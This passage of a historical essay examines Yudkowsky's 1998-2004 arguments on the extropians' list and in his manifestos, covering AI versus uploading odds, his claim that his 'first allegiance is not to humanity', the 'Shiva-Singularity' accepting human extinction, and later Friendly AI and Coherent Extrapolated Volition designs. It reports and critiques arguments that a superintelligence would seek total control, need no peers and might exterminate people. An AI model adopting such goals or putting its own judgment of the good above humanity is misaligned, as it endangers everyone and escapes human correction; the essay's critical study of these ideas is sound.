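His dates put uploading twenty years after AI, so *U* is smaller than *A*, and AI is the better choice whenever *b* is at least as large as *w*. The value of *w* is one in a hundred for the luckiest person and one in six billion for an average one. He therefore concluded that, "almost regardless" of the odds of hostility, a person had the best chance of getting whatever he wanted by creating an AI Power as fast as possible. In a message that den Otter answered on 27 July, Yudkowsky took 10% as an extremely pessimistic chance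 that AIs would be benevolent and 1% as an extremely optimistic chance of being among the first six people to upload, and declared AI ten times better.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology. On 1 August he wrote that two nations had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, but they had built their arsenals slowly and in view of each other, and the weapons could not copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, he wrote, one man in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours of developing the basic unit. There would be too many players for any balance of power, and nothing would discourage a first strike.

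### Where the calculation fails

By the end of 2015 there had been no nanotechnological war, and the machines to fight one did not exist. By the end of 2020 there was still no AI Power. The forecasts may have been reasonable despite being wrong, but the argument depends almost entirely on their dates. If no war is coming, humanity can survive a delay of some years in building AI and use that time to learn how to make it safer.

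Den Otter disputed Yudkowsky's dates at the time. Yudkowsky's own schedule put nanotechnology five years before AI, and den Otter remarked on 24 July that this was ample time to wipe out civilisation if nanotechnology was so dangerous. On 5 August he pointed out a worse inconsistency. Yudkowsky expected almost everything Drexler had written about to follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, yet he placed uploading twenty-five years after it. His source for the uploading date of 2040 was an article by Ralph Merkle. Den Otter said the article extrapolated from conventional technology, left out nanotechnology and did not contain the forecast Yudkowsky attributed to it. He bet that with nanotechnology, uploading could be feasible in about 2020, at the same time as AI. The two plans would then have been equally quick, and much of the case against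 uploading would have disappeared.

The calculation also treats *b*, the probability of a friendly superintelligence, as fixed. Yudkowsky told den Otter that he preferred the 1% because it looked like something he could increase, whereas *b* was "absolute". If *b* were fixed, an AI designer could only make AI arrive sooner. But designers have more influence over *b* than over anything else in the formula, and Friendly AI makes no sense as a project unless they can change it.

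The calculation also counts every hostile outcome as the same loss. On 1 August, den Otter objected that a full nuclear war would leave most people alive, and that some could survive even a nanotechnological war by holding out or moving into space, while a malevolent AI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was wrong. He expected nanotechnology to be able to wipe out all multicellular life, and he saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and toasting it to charcoal.

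Den Otter may have been too hopeful about the war, but the difference between a war with survivors and extinction matters a great deal. Suppose a war killed nine people in ten. Six hundred million would remain, and their descendants could rebuild. The calculation treats this as a total loss, so the case for haste would be the same even if every likely war left survivors. Someone who minded the end of the species would accept a considerable risk of such a war to avoid a smaller risk of an AI that killed everyone. A hostile Power might also do worse than kill. Den Otter later mentioned torture and being stranded forever in a backwater simulation, but the calculation can't count either as worse than extinction because it scores every failure as zero.

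Yudkowsky thought even the gain from delay was small. Den Otter said that if death was the likely outcome, an extra decade of life was better than nothing. Yudkowsky calculated the gain for the whole species. Humans had already lived about five trillion years in total (fifty thousand years at an average population of a hundred million), so ten more years for six billion people would add about 1%. Den Otter replied that the decade mattered to the person who got it, and asked what earlier generations had to do with it. He was right, because the years other people have already lived don't make another sixty billion less worth having.

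### "My first allegiance is not to humanity"

Yudkowsky had offered den Otter selfish reasons for building AI quickly. In July 1999 a third list member, Hughes, prompted Yudkowsky to give his own reasons. In *IA vs. AI was*, Hughes (1999) agreed with den Otter that it was surprising how many fierce individualists were eager to throw themselves at the mercy of a machine. Hughes had been promoting intelligence amplification instead, and felt alienated from the movement as a result. He had a low opinion of Moravec and Minsky, whom he said most people on the list worshipped as heroes. He had found Minsky contemptuous in person, and Minsky's behaviour at Extro 3, an Extropy Institute conference, had persuaded him that many AI researchers "do *not* have our best interest in mind".

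Yudkowsky, who was nineteen, replied within the hour. "Be sure to include me in that list," he wrote, since he had "openly declared" that his "first allegiance is not to humanity". Den Otter asked the next day what Yudkowsky was willing to kill everyone on earth, including himself, to achieve.

On 1 August Yudkowsky said that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and that his position wasn't a matter of allegiance to AIs, although the sentence sounds like a declaration for the machines. He didn't know what was right, thought nobody else did either, and wanted to create a superintelligence that could find out. He would leave it to the superintelligence whether to replace people or upload them. He called Moravec "only half a fanatic" for having a preference. He said he would move against Moravec if Moravec actually advocated human extinction or tried to program it into the first AIs,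 and against anyone who advocated human survival at all costs.

Yudkowsky left the question of succession for the machines to decide and promised in advance to accept their answer. He did not claim that a machine civilisation would be better than ours, so his position doesn't fit neatly among the answers to that question. He also didn't think it set him against people who wanted humanity to survive. He wrote that it was not his job to care about humanity's survival, but that AI remained humanity's best chance even on days when he put the odds of benevolence at 10%.

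On other days Yudkowsky put the odds at 30% or 70%, and he settled on 50% as a compromise. He had told Lorrey in March that predicting how the Powers would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". One of his reasons was that no motive he could think of for the Powers fitted the astronomical evidence. If they were hungry, he asked, why had none spread out at the speed of light and eaten the Earth already? If they wanted to encourage others to have a Singularity, why had none sent robots to help? He could imagine Powers preserving humans in one case, if killing them would scare other species away from a Singularity of their own. In that case, he added, he would commit suicide to free his share of the resources, unless even that might frighten someone off.

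Den Otter held that survival is a prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky replied that survival is useful for most goals, but that a person who wanted to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die for the cause. If AIs exterminated him, he argued, it would be because they no longer needed him to achieve the goals he shared with them, so his survival would have lost its value. He wanted those goals achieved whether or not he lived to see it.

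The answer refutes den Otter's claim about survival, but it does not show that survival matters only as a means. A life can be worth something in itself even though some goals can be achieved without it. Yudkowsky used Occam's razor to rule this out, because he could generate choices without assuming it. But Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and being short does not make a list of values more likely to be correct.

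Den Otter's own theory was just as bare, since he thought that every goal came down to pleasure and that dead people get none. But one of his objections doesn't depend on that theory. He wrote that a Power could be far cleverer than any human and still be flawed, and that it might kill everyone and discover "five minutes" later that it had been wrong. He reminded Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's own views had changed radically before. Yudkowsky had just described the change himself. He had once been sure that the Singularity was an absolute good and that the Powers would be nice, but now he didn't have "the vaguest idea" what absolute good was. Someone whose view of the good has changed that much in a few years has a strong reason to avoid irreversible acts.

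Yudkowsky accepted a version of that principle when he thought about other people. In March, Lee Daniel Crocker had asked Yudkowsky whether he considered him sane or dangerous. Yudkowsky put Crocker with the sane, because he thought neither of them would consider doing anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach the truth from any starting point. He worried that den Otter might run amok as a first-stage transhuman. But creating a superintelligence with a 50 percent chance of being benevolent would also be irrevocable, and Yudkowsky planned to do it without a superintelligence to advise him.

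### More on cooperation

Den Otter's case against AI assumed that a superintelligence would see humans as slow, predictable and messy. Den Otter argued that people had evolved altruism because they were weak and needed one another, so a mind that needed nobody would drop it, then seek total control and remove possible competitors.

More joined the thread on 28 July, saying he had only just started reading it. He found the reasoning puzzling because it also implied that adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competition from them. He would see Africa's rise as a massive contribution to the world's ideas, goods and services, not a threat to anyone. He asked why a superintelligence should feel harmed when humans became uploads and gave it more persons to deal with. He wrote that true omnipotence was a fantasy for religions, and that anything short of it "should benefit from cooperation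 and exchange".

Den Otter replied that a mind able to build more computing modules and experiment with new ways of thinking has no need of peers, so their value to it is zero. Because peers also use up resources and may have hostile goals, he lowered their value to minus one. He concluded that cooperation was for the weak and limited. Yudkowsky wrote "No argument here" under den Otter's claim that a superintelligence needs no peers, though the two disagreed about nearly everything else.

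More's examples involve partners of roughly comparable ability, whom nobody can profitably rob. Economists argue more broadly that even someone who does everything better gains by trading, because his time is limited and he can leave some of the work to others. But he must gain more by trading than he would by taking the others' land and materials and using them himself. Trade with humans might not offer a superintelligence that much, and Moravec's free-market robots had priced people out of existence without hating anyone. Den Otter's opposing argument depended on a superintelligence caring about staying alive and in charge. Yudkowsky later pointed out that if becoming a Power could remove concern for others, it was equally likely to remove concern for oneself.

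More did not rely on trade alone. He conceded that some superintelligences might well want to wipe people out and agreed that humans should meet them from a position of strength. He too favoured augmenting human intelligence, though he was unsure how far anyone could influence the pace of research. Unlike Moravec and, if More had read him correctly, Yudkowsky, he had no interest in being superseded by something better: "I want to *become* something better." Because he envisaged a future of people who had changed, the doubt Vinge had raised about the embryo and the child applies to him more than to anyone else in the thread.

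### The odds in 2000

In January 2000 den Otter argued that without hard data either way, people must assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied, and asked what had changed den Otter's mind. Den Otter had not changed his mind. He explained on 9 January that he thought the chance of death was much greater than 50%, and had used a conservative figure because it was less controversial in a discussion. He also distinguished survival from a good life, which Yudkowsky had treated as the same thing. He argued that a 50% chance of surviving meant only a 25% chance of paradise, because the survivors might live at the mercy of something that could turn on them at any time.

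So the 50% was a debating concession, and the 25% was half of it. Yudkowsky's figures were no better founded. When den Otter asked in March where he got a 30% chance of success with AI, he answered that he had pulled it "out of thin air". Den Otter replied that it could then be anything, including less than 0.1%, which was Yudkowsky's figure for uploading. Yudkowsky had at least derived the uploading figure, by reasoning that if a thousand people upload together and only one can come out on top, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. But den Otter rejected the assumption that there could be only one winner. He thought uploaded minds able to destroy one another would be more likely to make a deal.

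By 26 March 2000 the two had agreed on a range of 10% to 70% for AI, although den Otter found it somewhat optimistic. He said a patient facing an operation with those odds would want his cryonics team standing by. Yudkowsky's plan had changed more than the numbers. He now proposed a "Sysop", an AI that would work like an operating system for everyone, doing what people asked and protecting them from one another. Den Otter thought that superintelligent uploads could safely keep mindless Sysops as servants. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could build a Sysop that reliably served one person could build one that reliably protected humanity.

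Yudkowsky also no longer treated the outcome as wholly beyond a designer's control. Eight months earlier he had treated the probability as absolute. Now he wrote that the failure of a badly designed goal system was "Something I Control", and he distinguished it from the possibility that every goal system would fail however he designed it. The archive doesn't show whether den Otter's objections caused the change, but by then Yudkowsky was working on the design of goal systems, which would be enough to explain it.

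He still put any objective purpose ahead of altruism because, he said, an objective purpose would be real and altruism was "only a shadow of evolution". If the universe had no objective purpose, he would adopt altruism as his goal. The Sysop would have followed the same rule, so it would have protected humans only as long as it found no objective purpose that took precedence.

### SL4, and the people behind the messages

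SL4 opened in February 2000, while this exchange was still going on. Nearly five years later, in an SL4 discussion of the economic impact of AI, Yudkowsky called his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. He raised it as an example of how other people's questions can distort one's thinking. He asked himself whether he would have made the mistake if people on the extropians' list hadn't kept bothering him about the subject, and decided that he would have. "Inevitable benevolence" fits what he had believed before September 1998 better than what he told den Otter in 1999, when he said that he might as well flip a coin. Anyone who knew only the SL4 message would think he had been more confident about the Powers in those years than he was.

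The earlier messages also have weaknesses as evidence. Yudkowsky's "Breaker of Dreams" passage and his forecasts of March 1999 come from den Otter's replies, and den Otter chose which parts of Yudkowsky's messages to quote. The copies are on diyhpl.us, which is unconnected with the Extropy Institute, and according to their footer a program generated the archive in November 2002, so it would be safer to check any exact wording against a second copy. Den Otter gave only an initial for his first name. His surname is a real Dutch one and may have been his own, but the messages alone aren't enough to confirm who he was or what he did for a living.

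Both men also enjoyed arguing. Den Otter wrote that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI "wouldn't be all that hard", followed by a winking face, and Yudkowsky answered, "One bullet, no more Specialist." When den Otter accused him of punching holes in a sinking ship, Yudkowsky thanked him for the metaphor, said that humanity would sink regardless, and hoped that people could learn to breathe water. Yudkowsky was nineteen and writing to a sparring partner, so he may have been exaggerating, but he defended the same view of his allegiance at length, with reasons, from July 1999 to March 2000, which makes it hard to dismiss as a pose.

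It is harder to say how many people agreed with either of them. Only a few members speak in these threads, and Yudkowsky's later fame probably draws readers to the ones he wrote in. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on an online AI debate that included More and Yudkowsky, counts both among the icons of the list. Hughes believed that he and den Otter were in the minority and that most members revered Moravec and Minsky, but he was complaining when he said so. Within five days, the president of the Extropy Institute wrote to the list that he too preferred augmenting people to building independent superintelligences.

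## Yudkowsky's manifestos before Friendly AI

When Yudkowsky told den Otter in 1999 that he served "that-which-is-right", he was relying on a theory he had written down a year earlier. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) replied to the September 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity with what he called a series of educated guesses. He based them on a much longer text, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, about a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and improves itself. He expected it to stall for a while, come to understand its own design and then quickly surpass human intelligence. His prediction of what it would want after that depended on his view of morality.

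### Goals that dissolve

Yudkowsky held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths outlast lies in a mind that keeps growing. An AI might start with some goals it can justify by reasoning and others that its programmers simply put in. Each time it rewrites itself, it re-examines all of them with a better understanding. The justified goals survive because the AI can work out the reasons for them again, but if an arbitrary goal disappears at any stage, nothing brings it back. He argued that eventually only the logical goals remain, and the AI does whatever is really good.

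Yudkowsky didn't claim to know what the ultimate good was, though he thought the most plausible candidate was the experience of pleasure. He admitted that he had called the Powers ethical with no idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might require humanity's atoms.

He thought human wishes were no more likely than programmed ones to survive the growth to superintelligence. Some transhumanists expected to become superintelligent and go on enjoying chocolate. Yudkowsky considered this wishful thinking, since the taste for chocolate would have to override better-founded goals at every stage of growth, so completely that no doubt ever built up. He wrote that he wouldn't hesitate to give up his own arbitrary goals and had already done so as far as he could.

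In the document, Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that there is a cutoff point beyond which logical goals are certain to win, not merely likely to, at least in seed AIs that humans could design. This is not the chance of human extinction, or his chance that logical goals would win, which he put at "near-certain" whether or not they could conceivably lose.

Yudkowsky did list exceptions. He gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence becoming certain that no goal has any value and then ceasing to act. He rated it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences could keep arbitrary goals, including ones programmed by humans. Anyone who hopes to build an AI that stays fond of people needs something like this last possibility to be true, unless the ultimate good happens to include fondness for people.

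### Three questions about human survival

Yudkowsky reduced humanity's fate to three questions. Do superintelligences still need to be efficient, and so have a use for our atoms? Do they consider humans valuable? If they do, would they upgrade us by force? The table gives the outcome he assigned to each combination of answers.

| Do they need our atoms? | Do they value humans? | Would they upgrade us by force? | What happens to humans |
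|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | Death |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Transformation into superintelligences or survival as humans forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of us remains |
| No | Yes | Yes | Transformation into superintelligences |
| No | Yes | No | Survival in a simulated world until we "grow up" |
| No | No | Does not arise | Survival, probably with all the computing capacity we want, or else simply left alone |

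Only one row explicitly has everyone dying, but the rows need not be equally likely. Yudkowsky wrote that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, that these changed from month to month, and that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. If the first two questions were independent and each had even odds, the chance of everyone dying would be one in four. He didn't make that calculation, and by the following March he was calling the whole matter a fifty-fifty coin flip.

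Transformation may also be less of an escape than the table suggests. Among his exceptions, Yudkowsky described an "Archive" in which superintelligences keep copies of people's old selves running, because nothing of the old personality remains beyond a certain level of intelligence. He thought the Archive would probably be the most enjoyable future from a human point of view, but gave it a low probability. Without it, people whom the machines upgraded by force might cease to exist, just like those the machines took apart.

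### Acting for a good that nobody has identified

Yudkowsky's solution to the problem of how to act when nobody knows what is good goes back to his first manifesto, *Staring Into the Singularity*. In it he proposed hastening the Singularity as an "interim meaning of life", to serve until somebody intelligent enough found the real one. He published it a few months after reading Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message of September 1998, he recalled that when he read the book's passage on the Singularity, he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

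By 1999 he had a more formal version, which Yudkowsky explained to Bostrom that February. An AI starts with no goals at all. It considers two possibilities, that some goal has value and that no goal does. If nothing has value, every choice is as good as every other, so that possibility can't favour any of them. Let *p* be the chance that some goal has value, and *D* the difference in value between two choices if it does. The expected difference between the choices is then

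*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *D*

As long as *p* is above zero, its size does not affect which choice is better. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without having to believe it does. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called his own philosophy the same system "for humans". A person who follows it helps create a superintelligence because a superintelligence is the most likely to discover what the valuable goal is.

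A month after the exchange with Bostrom, Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out a third possibility, that a goal can have value only to the person who holds it. He wrote that his own goals were very real but had value only to him.

This does more damage than it may seem to. Let *q* be the chance that Fabulich is right about value, and *S* the difference that a choice makes to the goals of the person choosing. The sum becomes

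*p* × *D* + *q* × *S*

and *q* doesn't cancel. Suppose the choice is whether to build a machine that may use everyone for atoms. Nobody knows whether *D* is positive or negative, because nobody knows what the objective good is. But most people know that *S* is negative and very large, since they want to live and want their children to live. It may be hard to put *D* and *S* on a common scale. Still, a person who takes Fabulich's possibility seriously can't leave their own goals out of the decision, as Yudkowsky's reasoning did.

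Yudkowsky replied the same morning that his old description was out of date and that he had "decoupled" the system from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This answers the objection as far as the AI's design goes, but it undermines the 1998 argument, which asked people to defer to a superintelligence because it would have found out what was right for everyone. That reason doesn't apply if the AI's choice is correct only to itself.

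### Knowing what is good and being moved by it

Even if Fabulich was wrong, and there are moral truths binding on everyone that a superintelligence would discover, it would not necessarily act on them. A machine whose only goal is to make copies of some worthless object could learn that suffering is bad in the same way it learns the melting point of lead, and use the fact to predict what humans will say. The fact would change the machine's behaviour only if it connected with a goal the machine already has.

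Yudkowsky's comparison with truth and lies hides this gap. A false belief tends to get its holder into trouble because it leads to wrong predictions, but a goal makes no predictions, so no discovery about the world can refute it. The copying machine would also judge any change to itself by the number of copies that would result, so a change that made it stop caring about copies would rate very poorly.

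Yudkowsky's own AI design might well have discarded arbitrary goals, because it included a mechanism to check whether each goal had a justification. Two days after his message to Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined the two of them building nearly identical AIs. Bostrom's AI would start with the goal of maximising joy, and Bostrom would delete the justification check or exempt that goal from it. If a designer can leave the check out, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee moral convergence, which also depends on how the AI is designed.

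He had a reply to this, which he described to Bostrom as a formal result. He argued that any AI that learns and reasons about itself will form general rules about goals, for example that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. Such rules can produce new goals, which may conflict with its original ones. An AI with the goal of making humans happy would also know that its programmers gave it that goal, and would form its own estimate of the goal's value, "probably but not necessarily positive".

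This is a good reason to fear that an AI's goals will drift, but not to think that they will drift towards what is right, or that two AIs with different starting points will end up in the same place. Yudkowsky's evidence from people has a similar weakness. He cited a long tradition of slightly more intelligent humans who replaced evolution's goals with their own. A couple who use contraception do defeat the reproductive purpose of their sex drive, but usually for the sake of other things they evolved to want, such as comfort or more time with the children they already have. They haven't reasoned their way to a goal that any mind would share.

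A machine could be superb at physics, engineering and strategy without wanting to avoid doing wrong. Some people would say that such a machine doesn't fully understand that something is wrong, because part of understanding this is wanting not to do it. That may be true of people, but a machine that lacked this understanding would be no less dangerous.

To avoid having to settle the disagreement, Bostrom proposed that designers give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and leave them free to think about morality. He reasoned that if an objective morality exists, they would discover it and change their values anyway, so Yudkowsky should have no objection. The proposal would sacrifice little if superintelligences do converge on an objective morality, and might save everyone if they do not. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, but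 a lot happier if designers supplied knowledge from which the AI could derive such goals itself. He worried that an AI with both an imposed goal and its own version of the same goal might go insane if the two conflicted.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had been much less accommodating. The design document contained a "Prime Directive", a rule that programmers should never let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into an AI. *SITE*, his message announcing the document, listed the section as "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". On the extropians' list, Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky asked whether they should therefore throw in all the coercions they wanted, and called that suicidal.

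Lorrey suggested telling an AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, which he expected would lead it to treat others well. Yudkowsky called this "exactly wrong", because he considered anything an AI could not think up by pure logic alone a coercion. He added in a second reply that day that Lorrey was not supposed to "tell" the AI anything.

If Yudkowsky was mistaken about convergence, his safety rule was dangerous, because a programmer who obeyed it would not give the AI even a simple preference for keeping people alive. Yudkowsky warned in *Singularity Analysis* that programming goals into a superintelligence was incredibly dangerous and "must not be tried", but in that case such goals might have been people's only protection. He gave his own account of the error in 2008.

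### Extermination as a goal to share

Yudkowsky (1999) expressed the same outlook more cheerfully in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, where he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He argued that hardly anyone would deny that something smarter than humans might evolve or be created within a few million years. He added that readers who accepted this might as well accept that technology would produce it within their lifetimes.

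But even if successors are likely, it doesn't follow that humanity's role is to produce them, just as the certainty of death doesn't make dying the purpose of a life. The phrase "become or create" also groups together two very different futures, as Minsky's use of "children" did.

*The Singularitarian Principles* had to unite people who expected either future. Most of the principles describe common opinions, which a member could reject. But Globalism, the rule that members must share whatever fate they foresaw for humanity, was part of the definition of a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky compared it to the definition of a libertarian, who wants liberty for everyone, whether from altruism, self-interest or an astrologer's advice. He called someone who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind a "posthumanist". He was strict partly because he feared that somebody would hijack the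 movement and its members would end up "being correctly called Nazis".

The rule keeps out people who would sacrifice everyone else for their own benefit. But exterminating people who never agreed to it is no fairer to them if those responsible die too.

Yudkowsky hoped for something much better, which he called Apotheosis, a future in which every human being could grow in mind and character forever, without limit. He wrote movingly about the 150,000 people who died each day and said that he was working to end child abuse, poverty, torture and death permanently. He hoped that the ultimate good would turn out to be an Apotheosis, but he refused to hope for any Apotheosis that went against it.

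Under the principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky considered the worst case, in which people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He named this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because "dying in the creation of something better" seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He conceded that it was far less attractive than Apotheosis, and that the best available action is not always a good one.

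The comparison with war is partly convincing. If a war is about to kill everyone anyway, the machines take only the time people had left, and they leave something behind. The comparison with old age is less convincing, because people who die of old age have had their lives, and their children and grandchildren go on living. The Shiva-Singularity would kill the children and grandchildren too.

Yudkowsky's argument against delay also becomes an argument for delay if the Singularity is certain to kill everyone. He wrote that delaying the Singularity would condemn many people then living to die of old age, and mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he would like them to stay that way. But delay causes those deaths only if the Singularity would prevent them. If it would kill everyone instead, each year of delay gives six billion people another year of life. He said that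 all of humanity could share the goal, but he offered no reason to think that they would, or that anyone could go ahead if they didn't.

Two of his other principles support opposite conclusions here. Under Intelligence, he reasoned that nearly everyone in the past, including his earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong, and that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be discovered as he had already found. He therefore deferred to greater minds. Under Nonsuppression, he wrote that the end doesn't justify the means because so often the end never arrives or proves worthless. He used this to argue against suppressing dangerous technologies, but it applies more strongly to killing everyone for the sake of a successor whose worth nobody could check beforehand.

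### The layers of the text

After Yudkowsky's revision of April 2001, the *Principles* contained opinions from several different years. The description of Apotheosis dates from 9 September 1999 at the latest, when *Dreams of Transcendence* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quoted a draft of it from an unpublished work. By then, Yudkowsky already distinguished between serving the ultimate good and hoping for what it might turn out to be. The thought about spare atoms dates from 1998.

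The references to Friendly AI are among the latest additions. In one of them, under Globalism, Yudkowsky suggested that an enormously powerful AI might still respect the choices of every individual. Planning for that would have been inconsistent with his view in 1998 that nobody should tell an AI anything.

Another sentence, which is harder to date, departs further from the old theory. Yudkowsky wrote that if there was no "ultimate good" and no objective morality, Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose. In *Singularity Analysis* he had considered the same possibility, that life is meaningless, and had given its result as "Who cares?" In the later sentence he accepted that goals can matter because somebody holds them, as Fabulich had urged, but only as a second choice if there was no objective good.

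### The argument from survival

Yudkowsky also made an argument that requires no theory of morality. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world unless a superintelligence came first, a forecast he also used against den Otter. In December 1999 he gave both reasons in one sentence, writing that the purpose of AI was to bring about the next step into the future and to end human history "before it gets ugly". Both reasons led to the same action, so he never had to decide which mattered more.

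In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky turned the survival argument into a programme for building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He defined failure as any event that permanently prevented the Singularity by destroying all intelligent life in the Solar System. Billions of deaths would "probably" count as at least a partial failure. He ranked the survival of the species above that of individuals, himself included, and wanted survival stations in space if nanotechnology came first. He reasoned that if intelligence survived anywhere in the Solar System, somebody would eventually write an AI. He also considered preserving AI research in Australia, where people might live through a nuclear war that set civilisation back by ten or fifty years.

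These plans would have protected humanity, but under this definition humanity's survival mattered largely because it kept the Singularity possible. Yudkowsky added, however, that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as they could.

He also proposed choosing between plans by multiplying the probability of each possible future under a plan by its value, adding up the results and picking the plan with the highest total. In his example, one plan has a 30% probability of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% probability of leading to the Singularity. Another lowers these probabilities to 20% and 45%. He said that he never did the arithmetic himself and relied on rough magnitudes.

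The percentages leave a 20% chance that neither event happens under the first plan, and a 35% chance under the second. If the war counts as 0, the Singularity as 1 and a world with neither as *x*, the first plan scores 0.50 + 0.20*x* and the second 0.45 + 0.35*x*, so the second is better whenever *x* is more than a third. Someone who is content with ordinary human history will put *x* well above that and choose the second, safer plan. Yudkowsky thought that ordinary history was bound to end when people either blew themselves up or invented better minds, so he saw a world with neither event as worth little more than its chance of reaching the Singularity later.

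The sum also gives every Singularity the same value, including one that kills everyone. Yudkowsky defended this by arguing that the world was heading for destruction, so nobody could "afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity they got. He thought it hardly mattered whether a superintelligence started out as a human baby or a baby AI, and that even people who disagreed should not obstruct AI, since infighting would only make the war more likely. By that reasoning, making an AI safer used up time needed to reach the Singularity before the world was destroyed. Within about two years he had published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for a safe AI.

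## Friendly AI design documents and their rivals

In 1998 Yudkowsky told programmers never to give an AI a goal it couldn't have worked out for itself. But *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) said that designers have to build in an AI's benevolence. Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard proposed rival goals over the next few years, and Yudkowsky replaced his own. Anyone who designs a superintelligence has to settle how much human survival counts in its goals, if only by leaving it out, so these documents are more definite on the subject than most of the mailing-list arguments.

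Nobody built any of the machines, so the documents show what their authors would have tried to build at the time, but not how the machines would have behaved.

### Goals an AI can correct

Friendliness in the 2001 design meant benevolence towards people and other sentient minds, including respect for their wishes about their own lives. Such a goal needs no separate clause for human survival, because nearly everyone wants to live.

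Yudkowsky was more concerned with how an AI should hold its goals than with what they should be. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, which announced the first version on the extropians' list, Yudkowsky (2001) promised to cover topics including "programmer-affirmed supergoals" and "programmer-independence". A supergoal is a goal the AI pursues for its own sake. The programmers tell the AI what its supergoals are, but it treats their statements as evidence from fallible people and can revise its understanding later. Programmer-independence means that the AI's final goals should not depend on which well-meaning people write it.

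If programmers carelessly told an AI that only minds in human bodies matter, and the AI adopted this as its goal, it would ignore uploaded people forever and resist anyone who tried to change that goal. The kind of AI Yudkowsky wanted would ask why the programmers had said it. If they had spoken out of haste or prejudice, the AI would trust the statement less and look for what they had been trying to describe.

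An AI that can correct its makers' moral errors might decide that their concern for human survival was one of those errors. This would have been a serious danger in the 1998 design, but the new design gave the AI a human starting point for its moral reasoning. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, described an AI that would derive its supergoals from a "shaper network" of internal causes in which altruism was prominent. The AI would then judge concern for people by roughly human standards, and that concern would survive such criticism much more easily than criticism by a mind with no standards at all.

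Yudkowsky did not want to restrain the AI by force. In his short article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), he rejected endless safeguards against a machine acting or thinking in certain ways, and wrote, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He also did not want to stop other people's research. In the table of contents of the draft he circulated, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign.

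By June 2006 Yudkowsky had lost confidence in the design. He could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave a different answer to what a Friendly AI should do. He proposed that it should carry out what humanity would want on reflection. He thought choosing a goal was easier than specifying any goal at all that would not wipe out humanity by accident. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

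His proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he guesses that the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's "volition" is for box B, although his decision is for box A. The AI would work out something similar for everybody, about much harder questions:

1. It learns about each person, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain.
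2. It works out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once the hatred faded, his volition does not include the murder.
3. It works out how people would influence one another as they grew up further together.
4. It looks for wishes that agree. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one among 60%.
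5. It acts where there is enough agreement. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI more cautious. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would want, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person as they are now. The AI could rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want it to.

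The procedure starts from human beings, but Yudkowsky didn't think being human was good in itself. In a passage Goertzel quoted, he wrote that people have "the raw material for humaneness", such as compassion, curiosity and the wish to be better, along with a tendency to tribalism that has left deep scars. He wanted to cultivate the humane part, and thought human nature was "not a bad place to start". Starting from everyone also keeps the programmers from deciding humanity's future by themselves.

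The definition does not guarantee that humanity survives. If nearly everyone, after learning more and thinking better, would want humanity to give way to successors, the AI would presumably help bring that about. This is an inference from Yudkowsky's rules, which also make such an outcome hard to reach. The AI needs more agreement to steer humanity into one specific future than to keep it out of one, and it should leave options open where people have not yet decided, whereas succession would close nearly all of them.

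Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be wary of instructions from people's distant future selves. He imagined an 80% probability that those selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably justified stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they had. By the same reasoning, the AI shouldn't replace humanity just because the minds people might become in a million years would approve. This was a great change from the Shiva-Singularity, in which Yudkowsky had been ready to accept extermination for the sake of something better.

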